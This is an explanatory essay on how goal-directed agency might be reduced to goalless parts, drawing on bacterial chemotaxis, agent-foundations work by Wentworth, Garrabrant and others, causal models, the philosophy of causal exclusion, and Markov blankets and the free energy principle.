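# Reductionist accounts of agency: how goal-directed behaviour arises from parts that have no goals

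## The problem of explaining agents by parts that are not agents

Reductionist accounts of agency try to explain how goal-directed behaviour arises in systems whose parts have no goals. Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about a particular kind of outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. An agent is a system whose behaviour one can explain by what it aims at and what it takes to be true, though accounts differ on what else an agent needs. Bacteria, people and some machines steer the world towards particular outcomes, yet they consist of atoms and molecules, which aim at nothing.

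Biologists, philosophers and cyberneticists (who study feedback and control in animals and machines) have all worked on this puzzle. More recently it has become a central topic of agent foundations, a small field that grew out of AI safety research. The essay *Agent foundations* describes the work as an attempt to understand something in the real world using almost entirely mathematical methods, and acknowledges that researchers are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

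### One event in two vocabularies

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre long, will soon gather around a grain of sugar placed in its dish of water. We can describe this behaviour in chemical terms. Each cell usually has between one and eight long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base that turns about a hundred times a second. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* explains that when all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward, a movement called a run. If any motor turns clockwise, its filament leaves the bundle and the cell tumbles to a new, random heading.

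*Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways visualized using cryoET* (Hadjidemetriou, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) describes the relay of proteins that sets the direction of the motors. Receptors in the cell membrane bind molecules from the water outside and control an enzyme called CheA, which passes phosphate groups to another protein, CheY. With a phosphate attached, CheY can bind to the motor and switch it to clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. According to *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming*, CheA becomes less active when an attractant binds to the receptors. The cell then tumbles less often, and its runs last longer.

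A slower loop then undoes the effect. One enzyme keeps adding methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity. Another enzyme removes them, and it works faster when CheA is active. So when CheA is less active, methyl groups build up until it returns to its usual rate. A steady concentration of sugar, high or low, therefore has little lasting effect on tumbling, but a rise temporarily reduces it. Runs that happen to go towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, so the random walk drifts towards higher concentrations.

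A much shorter account of all this is that the bacteria were looking for food and found it. Working scientists routinely talk this way. In *Motile Behavior of Bacteria* (2000), written for physicists, the Harvard scientist Howard Berg said that a cell finds better regions by measuring chemicals and "deciding whether life is getting better or worse". In the same paragraph he listed particle counters, rate meters and gear boxes among the cell's standard equipment.

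Both descriptions are correct, and the shorter one is useful because it predicts, without any chemistry, that the bacteria will follow if the sugar moves. But biologists lack a general way of getting from the chemistry to the purposes. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who came to the subject through systems biology and financial markets, made this complaint in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He said that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they write down are dynamical systems with a few feedback loops. (The dynamics of a system are the rule that gives its next state, or the probabilities of its next states, from its present state.) The equations contain no terms labelled "goal" or "belief".

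More data about an agent's parts would not be enough to explain its agency. In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, Wentworth imagines that biologists know the function of every gene and the speed of every reaction in a cell, and can simulate it well enough to predict every experiment correctly. If the cell processes information and pursues goals, one should be able to compute its beliefs and goals from the simulation, but it is unclear which equations one would solve. A computational biology professor he used to work with replied, "Isn't that, like, the entire problem of biology?" Wentworth poses the same puzzle about a fully mapped human brain, a trained neural network and a financial market with a complete record of its trades.

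One reader objected that the essay's loose use of "approximates" was misleading. The reader argued that a single neuron does not perform Bayesian reasoning even approximately, and that talk of beliefs and utilities adds nothing. The same reader doubted that behaviour alone could ever determine what a system prefers. Wentworth replied that this doubt assumes we can observe only the agent's behaviour, whereas someone who can see its internal workings can check what it computes. This is a fair reply about behaviour, but it does not answer the harder objection about beliefs. Someone who looks inside a cell finds methyl groups, and still needs a rule for telling which arrangements of them, if any, amount to a belief.

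### What a reduction has to show

A reduction of agency would show how parts without goals, arranged in the right way, produce goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour would still be real, just as rainbows are real even though we can explain them by droplets bending sunlight. Some explanations do show that their object never existed. Once a traveller in the desert understands that hot air is bending the light, there is no lake to explain. Whether goals are more like the rainbow or the lake is disputed, and a theory that settled the question by definition would have little value. A reduction can also proceed one level at a time, without deriving a bacterium from quantum mechanics. It can explain the bacterium's drift up a chemical gradient by its runs and tumbles, and explain those by its motors and proteins.

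Wentworth named this task the reductive agency problem in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020) and asked, "how are agenty systems built out of non-agenty pieces?" He suggested that a model with no agents may turn into one with agents once someone summarises the details in the right way.

Wentworth has also sketched the whole route from atoms to agents in about six hours of recorded lectures. He begins with two features of low-level physics: things directly affect only their neighbours, and the same rules hold everywhere. He then turns to chaos, which destroys most information about the details of a system's past, while conserved quantities such as energy persist. Next he asks what makes a lump of atoms the same object at a later time, or a copy of another lump, since evolution cannot start without things that copy themselves.

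From there the outline moves to chemistry. Some reactions make their own catalysts, membranes separate an inside from an outside, and a genome supplies a durable blueprint. Simple agents appear around this point, when a cell's behaviour begins to depend on what it detects. A cell can have a memory without a brain, because a chemical switch with two stable states stays in the state it was last pushed into. If a cell always gives up one resource for another at the same rate, that rate acts as their relative value, though nobody set it. Bodies with many cells follow, and finally minds, with general-purpose search, language and a model of themselves. Wentworth calls the result unpolished and full of guesswork, with big holes, and he expects much of it to be wrong. The outline is useful because it shows how many separate steps the phrase "built out of" covers.

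Some people in the field doubt that these steps add up to one deep mystery. The essay *We are confused about agency* argues against its own title, a common refrain in agent foundations, by comparing agency to biological life. Life has general principles, such as evolution, and hard limits from thermodynamics, but it also has many particular mechanisms, and no further secret unites them. Agency may likewise be intricate without being confusing. A reader replied that someone could have said the same of biology before Darwin, when people knew a lot about species but had no idea where they came from.

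In the AXRP interview, Wentworth draws a comparison with Newton, who had to get force, mass and acceleration right together because the evidence for each concept was how it fitted the others. He says "agency" names a similar cluster of concepts. It is too early to tell whether this cluster has an equivalent of Newton's laws. Either way, it makes sense to break agency into parts and see how far each can be explained.

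### The standard model starts with two boxes

Most of the mathematics of agents starts at a much higher level than the chemistry of a cell, usually with the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Math for AI Safety* (2026), by the mathematician Lionel Levine, defines it in full. At each step *t*, the world is in some state *z*, called the hidden state because the agent cannot see it. The agent receives a noisy, incomplete observation *x* of the state and then chooses an action *a*. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities *T* that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its next actions, from the history *h* of its observations and actions so far.

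A complete run of *N* steps then has the probability

p(z₁) × ∏ p(xₜ | zₜ) π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ).

The first product runs over all the steps, and the second runs over all the steps except the last. A utility function assigns a number to every complete run, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. To update the belief, it first carries the old one forward using its model of how its last action affects the world, then corrects the result for the new observation by Bayes's rule.

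Suppose someone models the bacterium this way. The hidden state is whether the cell is heading up or down the sugar slope. The observation is whether its receptors bound more sugar in the last moment than in the one before. Say a rise occurs 60 per cent of the time on an upward heading and 40 per cent of the time on a downward one (the numbers are invented, but readings at this scale are very noisy). Starting from even odds, one rise brings the belief in "up" to 60 per cent, and a second brings it to about 69. The actions are to run or to tumble, and the utility is the sugar the cell meets along the way. A sensible policy is to run while "up" is more likely and to tumble otherwise.

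This is a reasonable summary of what *E. coli* does, but the modeller supplied every item in it. The long product above has a separate factor for the agent, π, so the modeller has drawn the line between agent and world before any calculation begins. The modeller also builds in the utility and the belief. The POMDP is a good tool for working out what an agent with given aims should do, but it assumes the things that a reductive account of agency needs to explain.

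Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the field. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no clearly defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than the world she has to understand, and she can reason about herself and change herself. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Her parts can be damaged or improved, and they can work against each other.

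There is a well-developed theory of agents like Alexei, who are separate from their world. Its purest form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every environment that a computer could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI is a different kind of thing from these environments, because no computer can run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because its actions adapt to what it perceives but nothing in the environment, not even a hammer blow to the head, can overwrite its policy.

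The separation also causes a mathematical problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a world that contains two such agents. Each agent's environment then includes the other agent, which puts that environment outside the set of hypotheses AIXI uses. Theorems that assume the true environment is in that set no longer apply.

Researchers have begun to treat the agent as part of the world from the start. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a single large environment whose dynamics simulate the agent, an automaton, within a finite part of the environment's state. The agent is therefore necessarily smaller than its world. This is progress, but the theorist still decides which automaton to put there. A reductive theory would have to find the agent in dynamics where nobody had identified one beforehand.

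### Causal models and interventions

Much of the work on that search uses causal models. A causal model is a graph of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that gives the probabilities of its possible values based on the values of the variables with arrows into it. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside the model and leaves the other variables' mechanisms unchanged.

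Levine illustrates the idea with fire and smoke, with an arrow from fire to smoke. To use made-up numbers, suppose fires break out in 1 per cent of kitchens on a given evening, a fire produces smoke 90 per cent of the time, and cooking makes 5 per cent of kitchens without a fire smoky. Someone who sees smoke should raise the probability of fire from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Someone who fills the kitchen with smoke from a machine should leave it at 1 per cent, because the intervention has cut smoke off from its usual cause.

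Interventions matter for agency because a system's undisturbed behaviour may not show what it would do under other conditions. Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat signals for heat, which turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. The thermostat pursues its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, and watching it work normally would not reveal this.

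### Seven questions and five cases

A reductive theory of agency has at least seven things to account for.

1. Where does the agent end? The bacterium has a membrane, but its flagella stick out into the water. It is not obvious whether a thermostat includes the heater.
2. What does it steer towards? The bacterium swims up the sugar slope. One could name the target as sugar, or growth, or descendants, and these come apart when an experimenter supplies a chemical that binds to the receptors but does not feed the cell.
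3. Is the goal a fact about the system, or a convenient way for an observer to talk? People also say that water seeks its own level.
4. Where did the goal come from? A designer gives a thermostat its purpose. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts such assigned targets with the most basic goal of a living thing, which its own organisation generates: to go on existing as a viable unity.
5. What does it believe? The methyl groups on the receptors carry a trace of how much sugar there was a moment ago. Whether that trace is a belief, or only a chemical after-effect, depends on what a belief is.
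6. How can it choose? If physical law fixes the agent's next movement, it is unclear what it means for the agent to compare that movement with others it will never make. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent which reasons about its own program can even end up proving that it should take five dollars over ten.
7. How do many parts act as one? A cell has thousands of receptors and a person has trillions of cells, and some parts of a system may have aims of their own.

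Other lists overlap with this one. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) cites three criteria proposed in 2009: individuality, meaning the agent is distinct from its surroundings; interactional asymmetry, meaning the agent, not its surroundings, is the source of what it does; and normativity, meaning its behaviour can succeed or fail by some standard. These cover the boundary, choice and the goal, but not belief.

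Researchers also differ widely on what a system must do to count as an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some work in artificial intelligence counts thermostats as agents and that the biologist Michael Levin has argued that even memories can qualify. The paper reserves the word for systems that make decisions as deliberating humans do. Levine says that agency comes in degrees and asks what increases between a thermostat and a person.

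Arguments over the word will not settle much of this, so it helps to compare what each account implies about the same few systems. A ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and does so again after a push. A thermostat senses a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off to keep the temperature near a set value. A bacterium uses the chemistry described above to compare the present with the recent past and swim up a gradient of food. A lookup table is a policy that lists one action for every possible history of observations. With ten possible observations and twenty steps, it would need more than a hundred billion billion rows. A planner uses a model of the world to predict the results of several actions, scores the results and takes the action that scores best. A lookup table with enough rows can take all the same actions as the planner without predicting anything.

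## How a description without agents can yield one with agents

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, each summarising many details. We do this when we say that a bacterium is looking for food instead of describing its chemistry. Most summaries of a complicated system are useless, so it helps to know what makes one good before asking whether a good one could contain an agent.

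### Summaries that predict their own future

Suppose a hundred fleas live on two dogs, and every second one flea, picked at random, jumps to the other dog. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised this model to study how physical systems settle into equilibrium. A full description lists which dog each flea is on, and there are more than a million trillion trillion possible lists. A coarse-grained description gives only the number of fleas on the first dog. If that number is 70, the next jump has a 70 per cent chance of lowering it to 69 and a 30 per cent chance of raising it to 71. Knowing which 70 fleas they are would not improve the forecast.

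A coarser description records only whether the first dog has more than half the fleas. If the dog has 51, there is a 51 per cent chance that it loses its majority in the next second. If it has 90, there is no chance. The description doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it omits information needed to predict whether the majority will last.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved a general condition, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains using the Ehrenfest model of fleas jumping between two dogs. When a system's detailed states are sorted into groups, the next group depends only on the present one, whatever the starting condition, if and only if all the states in each group have the same total probability of moving into any given group. Grouping the states by the number of fleas on one dog meets this condition, but grouping them only by which dog has more fleas does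 not.

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, states a related condition in terms of information. Let X be the detailed state and Z the summary. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z).

Someone who knows every detail of the system's past can then predict the summary no better than someone who knows only the summary's past. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives fluid dynamics as an example, since one can predict how water flows without tracking its molecules.

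Rosas shows that symmetry can produce this property. The rule for the fleas stays the same if two of them swap names, so a description can safely ignore the names. He also tested the idea on a simulated network of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image, and settled into one of these patterns. Summaries based on these symmetries, such as one that kept the letter and ignored its orientation, predicted their own value 250 steps later much better than random summaries of the same size. The test favoured the symmetry-based summaries because he had built the symmetries into the network. A living cell has few exact symmetries, so descriptions of it can probably only come close to closure.

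A causal model should also correctly predict the effects of interventions, but models that use some familiar variables do not. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, that affect heart disease differently. Raising a patient's total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind goes up. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most definitions of causal abstraction fail in such cases because they assume that all the detailed interventions that count as one coarse intervention have the same effect.

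In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) connect prediction with intervention. They call a summary causally closed if its own past contains every distinction in the system's detailed past that matters to the summary's future, and they prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. Their example is software, where the value of c after a computer runs the command c = a + b depends on a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. However, if the detailed description of the system leaves out a hidden factor, a closed summary still gives the best available forecasts, but its predictions about interventions may be wrong.

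Many things without goals pass these tests. The position and speed of a ball in a bowl are enough to predict its later position and speed, without any data about its atoms. Rosas and colleagues note that even pure noise is closed, since no amount of detail helps to predict it. Closure identifies descriptions that need no lower-level detail to predict their own future, but finding the ones that contain agents takes a further test.

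### Actions that depend on a model

In the post *(A → B) → A*, Scott Garrabrant suggested what to look for when seeking agents in a description that doesn't mention them. Let A be the set of possible actions and B the set of possible outcomes. A function from A to B gives an outcome for each action, so it is a simple model of what the actions cause. The full formula describes something that takes such a model and returns an action. Garrabrant interprets this as an action happening because of what it would lead to, which he also calls "doing things on purpose".

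A bacterium can take two actions, running and tumbling, and each can have one of two outcomes, more sugar or less. This gives four possible models of which outcome follows each action. Running might bring more sugar and tumbling less, or the reverse, or both might bring more, or both less. A chooser assigns an action to each model. If the outcomes are numbers, one chooser is argmax, which returns the action with the highest number.

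With four models and only two actions, any chooser must take the same action for some different models, so its choice loses information about the model. With ten actions and two outcomes there are 1,024 models, so much more information is lost. Garrabrant thinks this loss is necessary for another reason. In a game, each player's action depends on how the outcome depends on that action, which depends on what the other player does. This dependence is circular, and it can avoid contradiction only if some information is lost.

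Readers of the post pointed out that a chooser that returns "run" for every model also fits the formula, so to count as an agent, a chooser must also vary its action with the model. They added that the formula allows for mistakes, because the agent aims at the outcome its model predicts for the chosen action, which may differ from the actual outcome.

Wentworth translated the formula into causal graphs. He draws part of the graph inside a cloud, which represents a model that can be used to set variables elsewhere in the graph. In his example, an investor can put in between zero and one dollar, and the payout depends on the amount. If someone intervenes to fix the payout, the investment stays the same when it is an ordinary variable with an arrow to the payout. But if the investor uses a model of the payout to choose the amount, the investment drops to zero, because investing no longer affects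 the payout. The two graphs can therefore predict different results from this intervention even when both perfectly fit the data collected without it.

The investor in this example learns of the change at once, because Wentworth uses the same model for the world and for the investor's beliefs. A real investor would have to find out. Wentworth regards a mismatch between the world and the investor's beliefs as a failure of the abstraction, which seems harsh, since every real agent is sometimes wrong.

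The test is also hard to pass. A thermostat in a cold room keeps signalling for heat even if someone cuts the wire to the heater. When biologists stick *E. coli* cells to a glass slide by their flagella, the motors keep switching direction in response to chemicals, although the cells can't swim. Neither system changes its action when the action stops having its usual effect, whereas a planner does once its model includes the change.

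### A cloud made of ordinary arrows

The physical world supplies only ordinary variables and arrows, and Wentworth argues that adding arrows will never turn such a graph into one with a cloud. A model that other variables depend on is a different type of thing from a variable. But coarse-graining an ordinary graph might produce one with a cloud. Wentworth's *public static what is abstraction* describes an abstraction as a simplified map that can still be used to answer some questions about the territory, including questions about interventions. The map's arrows need not match the territory's. For example, turning the knob on a thermostat changes the room's temperature, so a coarse graph can show a single arrow from knob to temperature, even though the detailed graph has influences running both ways between the heater and the air.

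To show that a cloud can appear in this way, Wentworth describes a hidden quantity, several independent measurements of it, and an outlier detector. In a version with invented numbers, ten thermometers hang in a tank of water at 20 °C. Each shows the true temperature plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. An alarm sounds if any reading differs from the average of the other nine by more than 0.5 °C.

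The difference between one reading and the average of nine others has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1 + 1/9), or about 0.105 °C. The threshold is therefore about 4.7 standard deviations away, and any one thermometer crosses it by chance about twice in a million rounds. Ten thermometers produce a false alarm about once in 48,000 rounds, or roughly once a month at one round a minute.

If someone sets the third thermometer to 25 °C, the other nine still average about 20 °C, so the difference is about 5 °C and the alarm sounds. A setting of 20.2 °C would almost never trigger it. If they pick a value at random between 0 and 40 °C, the alarm fails to sound about one time in forty.

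In the ordinary causal graph of this equipment, arrows run from the water temperature to the ten readings, and from the readings to the alarm. One can also draw a coarser graph, in which a cloud contains the model "the temperature sets all ten readings" and the alarm depends on the cloud. The alarm is silent while the model is intact and sounds when one of the model's arrows is missing. Both graphs predict that cutting the third thermometer off from the water and setting it to 25 °C will trigger the alarm.

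The match holds only for some questions. If someone sets all ten thermometers to 25 °C, the alarm stays silent, although every arrow in the cloud is now missing. Wentworth therefore asks for a general theory of which ordinary models coarse-grain into which models with agents, and which questions we can answer with the coarse versions.

The alarm also does not satisfy Garrabrant's formula. Its model covers the water and the thermometers but not the alarm itself or anything the alarm causes. In Wentworth's scheme, a full agent needs an arrow from the cloud to a variable inside the same cloud. Connecting the alarm to a switch that disconnects the odd thermometer would give the alarm an effect but would not close this loop. For that, cutting the wire to the switch would have to change how the alarm responds to the same readings, and it would not.

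### Whether the molecules do all the work

Suppose someone found the missing theory, and the molecules of a bacterium really did coarse-grain into a seeker of sugar. An argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim suggests that the seeker would still have nothing to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents his argument as a clash between four plausible claims:

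1. Some events have mental causes. Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Jennie's arm has one in her nerves and muscles.
3. Mental causes are distinct from physical ones. Humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish, though different neural activity underlies the hunger.
4. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except by coincidence, as when a match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to a house.

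If the last three claims are true, Jennie's nerves cause her behaviour and her desire contributes nothing further. Kim's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the desire as a cause without identifying it with something physical.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that a cause is something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. When it pecks at a crimson card, the crimson colour is enough to ensure a peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card too, so the card's being red made the difference.

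They apply the same reasoning to intentions. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets, and predicted the target from the firing rates with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same rates. If the actual sequence had not occurred, another with the same rates would presumably have replaced it, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. On this account, the intention caused the reach and the exact sequence of firing did not, so the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* notes that other philosophers give a milder reply, that both levels cause the effect and this is not a problem.

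The result depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the experimenter has only a crimson card and a green one, any card that is not crimson is green, so both being crimson and being red make a difference. List and Menzies accept that both levels can be causes in some systems. They think one has to check each system, because the concept of causation alone does not determine which levels are causes.

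Kim meant a stronger kind of causation, in which a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies reply that nobody has clearly explained what production is, and that it cannot just mean ensuring a result. A man who takes the contraceptive pill will certainly not get pregnant, but the pill is not the reason. This reply may not convince readers who share Kim's intuition. But his argument also applies to much more than minds. Proteins consist of smaller things too, so the protein that makes a bacterium tumble would be no more a cause than Jennie's desire. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, observe that once we move causes down a level, it is hard to justify stopping above the smallest constituents of matter.

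*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* raises a more technical objection. A summary cannot change unless the details change, so nobody can intervene on the summary alone. Altering the brain's overall electrical activity, for example, requires altering what its neurons do. Interventions therefore cannot show that a higher level acts on the details that make it up. This is right, and it counts against the idea that an intention acts on the neurons that constitute it at that moment. But the monkey's intention comes before its reach. Changing the intention does require changing neurons, and the intervention is well defined as long as every way of changing the intention has the same effect on the reach. An intention may meet this condition, though total cholesterol does not.

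The same paper warns that measures of information, such as the closure condition, do not establish causation by themselves. For the same reason, the theorem of Rosas and colleagues requires a fully observed system. In such a system, they say, all the causes of a closed summary's future lie at the summary's own level.

This is a good reply to Kim, but it works just as well for the temperature of a room, which makes the difference to whether a thermostat turns on its heater. It shows that higher-level variables can be causes, but not that goals and beliefs are among them. List takes that further step in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, arguing that free will is a real higher-level phenomenon because it is indispensable for explaining what people do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) applies a similar standard to machines and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to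 view one as an intentional agent with a capacity for choice. There is a separate dispute about whether a goal that features in a good explanation is therefore real, or only useful to the person explaining.

### The disappearing agent

According to the standard theory of action, an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Critics say this describes events inside a person and leaves out the person who acts, which philosophers call the problem of the disappearing agent. Even if Jennie's desire causes her to eat a peach, for example, one might ask what role Jennie herself plays.

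Potter and Mitchell distinguish the standard theory's problem from Kim's. Kim replaces a large-scale description of the whole system with a small-scale one, whereas the standard theory replaces the whole system with one of its parts, at whatever scale. Defending higher-level causes therefore does not solve the standard theory's problem, because a desire is a higher-level cause but still only part of the agent.

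The philosopher David Velleman replied in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992). He agreed that the standard theory left something out, and asked what an agent does in producing an action. He answered that the agent weighs competing reasons and adds force to the stronger ones. He argued that a particular motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, can play this role. A person cannot step back and reject this motive as they can other motives, because asking whether there is good reason to have it is already an exercise of it. When this motive determines which reasons prevail, Velleman says, the agent has acted.

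Wallace, in *Agency*, argues that replies of this kind fail because they let part of a person's mind stand in for the person. The objector asked where Jennie was in the account, and the reply pointed to another of her mental states. A defender of Velleman can say that "the agent" names a role, and that there is no agent to find beyond whatever fills it. The dispute is therefore partly over whether a reductionist could give any answer to the objector's question. Wallace thinks one could, and proposes a different reduction based on grounding, the relation in which one thing exists or holds in virtue of others. The agent is then a real thing that depends on more fundamental things, so no single mental state has to take her place.

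Potter and Mitchell explain agency by the organisation of the whole organism. An organism's atoms come and go while its pattern of activity persists, and each process in the pattern helps maintain conditions the others need. The effect of an outside signal on a cell depends on the state of the rest of the cell. They list eight criteria for calling such a system a cause of its actions, including persistence, activity that starts from within and integration of the parts, and treat each as a matter of degree.

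*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* objects that integration only adds more interaction among parts. It proposes that the higher level has separate laws, which change the system's targets, while feedback control brings the lower level into line with those targets. This restores the agent, but if a physical system stores the targets, a complete description of its parts should include them, and it is hard to see how their laws could be independent of everything physical in the system.

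Potter and Mitchell's approach seems more promising for a reductive theory. We can say that a flock turned even though no single bird is the flock. Beyond this comparison, a theory still has to explain which parts belong to the agent and why their organisation amounts to acting, when a flock's may not.

### Summaries that a system makes for itself

In all the examples so far, an outside observer could have chosen the summary. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, argue that an agent must do some of the coarse-graining itself. The molecules in a cell's signalling network can combine in an enormous number of ways, but the reactions between them respond to only some of the differences between these combinations, so the network's own chemistry determines which differences matter. Horibe and Suzuki call this internal coarse-graining, as opposed to the summaries scientists make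 for their own convenience.

In the second half of their account, the summary variables constrain what the details do next. They call this downward causation, in a weak sense that involves no new forces and no exceptions to physical law. When *E. coli* gets warmer, it suppresses genes for respiration in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. Ordinary chemistry carries out the response, but physical law does not fix the link between warmth and oxygen. Bacteria can evolve to weaken that link when warming is no longer followed by a fall in oxygen. Over many generations, a lineage of bacteria can therefore change its response when the world changes, which a single cell in Wentworth's test could not do.

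Horibe and Suzuki define agency by two gaps. The internal gap is between the state a system anticipates and the state that comes about. For example, sugars and amino acids normally attract bacteria, but at very high concentrations they can upset the cell's balance of water or acidity. The result no longer matches what the cell's regulation anticipates, and the cell swims away. The external gap is between the system's own dynamics and the model an observer uses to describe it.

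This account excludes the ball in the bowl, because no part of the ball responds to a summary of its position. The thermostat is harder to exclude. In an old-fashioned one, the impacts of many air molecules determine a single quantity, the amount a metal strip bends. The bend switches on a heater, which speeds up the molecules. The bend is therefore a summary made inside the system, and it affects the details it summarises.

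Horibe and Suzuki also find internal coarse-graining in some artificial neural networks. They argue that organisms differ because their regulation generates its own goals, whereas designers assign a network its objective. On this view, the distinction between agents and other systems rests largely on where goals come from. The internal gap is also hard to measure in practice, because a biologist studying a bacterium must first work out which molecules carry the anticipation. That requires much the same rule for reading beliefs from chemistry that Wentworth found missing.

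## Drawing the line between an agent and its environment

The laws of physics are the same inside a bacterium as in the water around it, so they do not determine where the bacterium ends. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) raises the puzzle of why volumes of space that contain humans are usually far more dangerous than those without, even though the same laws hold in all of them.

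A general definition of the boundary between an agent and its environment has to be based on how variables depend on one another. The membrane seems like an easy place to draw the line for a cell, but a thermostat has no membrane, and a list of a cell's molecules does not show which ones form its edge. The best-known attempt at a general definition uses the Markov blanket, an idea from statistics.

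### Screening off the outside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. A blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

The vertical bar means "given". The bacterium provides an example with three variables, for which the numbers here are invented. The sugar level outside the cell is high half the time. Most of the receptors are bound 80 per cent of the time when sugar is high and 10 per cent of the time when it is low. CheA, the enzyme inside the cell that the receptors control, is inactive 90 per cent of the time when most of the receptors are bound and 5 per cent of the time otherwise.

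If we know only that the sugar is high, the chance that CheA is quiet is 73 per cent. If we know only that it is low, the chance is 13.5 per cent. So we can learn a lot about the inside from the outside. But if we already know that the receptors are bound, the chance is 90 per cent whether the sugar is high or low. The formula gives the same result. When the receptors are bound, the chance of high sugar is 0.89, the chance of a quiet CheA is 0.9, and the chance of both is their product, 0.8.

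Learning the value of one variable can also make two others dependent. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain this with a burglar alarm that either movement or a power surge can set off. Surges and movements are unrelated, but once you know the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like the alarm, a collider. Colliders are why a variable's blanket in a causal graph without loops has to include the other direct causes of its direct effects, as well as those effects and its own direct causes.

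### From a blanket to a belief

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a much larger theory, the free energy principle, on this idea. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) write in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that anything that reaches a certain kind of steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". The argument starts from dynamics described without reference to beliefs and goes roughly as follows.

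1. Sort the variables into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states form the blanket. Internal states do not directly affect sensory ones, and external states do not directly affect active ones. In a bacterium, the receptors would be sensory and the flagella active.
2. Assume a steady state, in which the system keeps changing but the probability *p*(*x*) of finding it in any state *x* stays the same. Define the surprise of a state as −log *p*(*x*), so that rare states have high surprise.
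3. Noise keeps knocking the system towards rarer states. Since the probabilities stay the same anyway, the rest of its motion must compensate. One can write that motion as *f*(*x*) = (*Q* − Γ)∇[−log *p*(*x*)]. The term with Γ, the strength of the noise, carries the system towards lower surprise, and the term with *Q* carries it round and round at constant surprise.
4. If there is a blanket, and no circulating motion links the two sides in the wrong way, the internal and active states move, on average, towards lower surprise. Their motion depends only on themselves and the sensory states.
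5. Each blanket state goes with a most likely internal state and also with a probability distribution over external states. Pair the two up. The internal state can then stand for a belief about the outside, and when it moves, the belief changes.

Step 3 is true of a ball in a bowl that someone keeps shaking, because it spends most of its time near the bottom and tends to roll back there. The talk of inference enters at step 5, through a quantity called variational free energy. For a blanket state *b* and a belief *q* about the outside, it is

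F = −log p(b) + KL(q ‖ p(outside | b)).

The first term is the surprise of *b*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the belief that Bayes's rule would give. The divergence is never negative, so the free energy F is never less than the surprise. Levine explains that lowering F while *b* stays fixed brings *q* closer to the Bayesian belief, and usually takes less computation than calculating that belief exactly.

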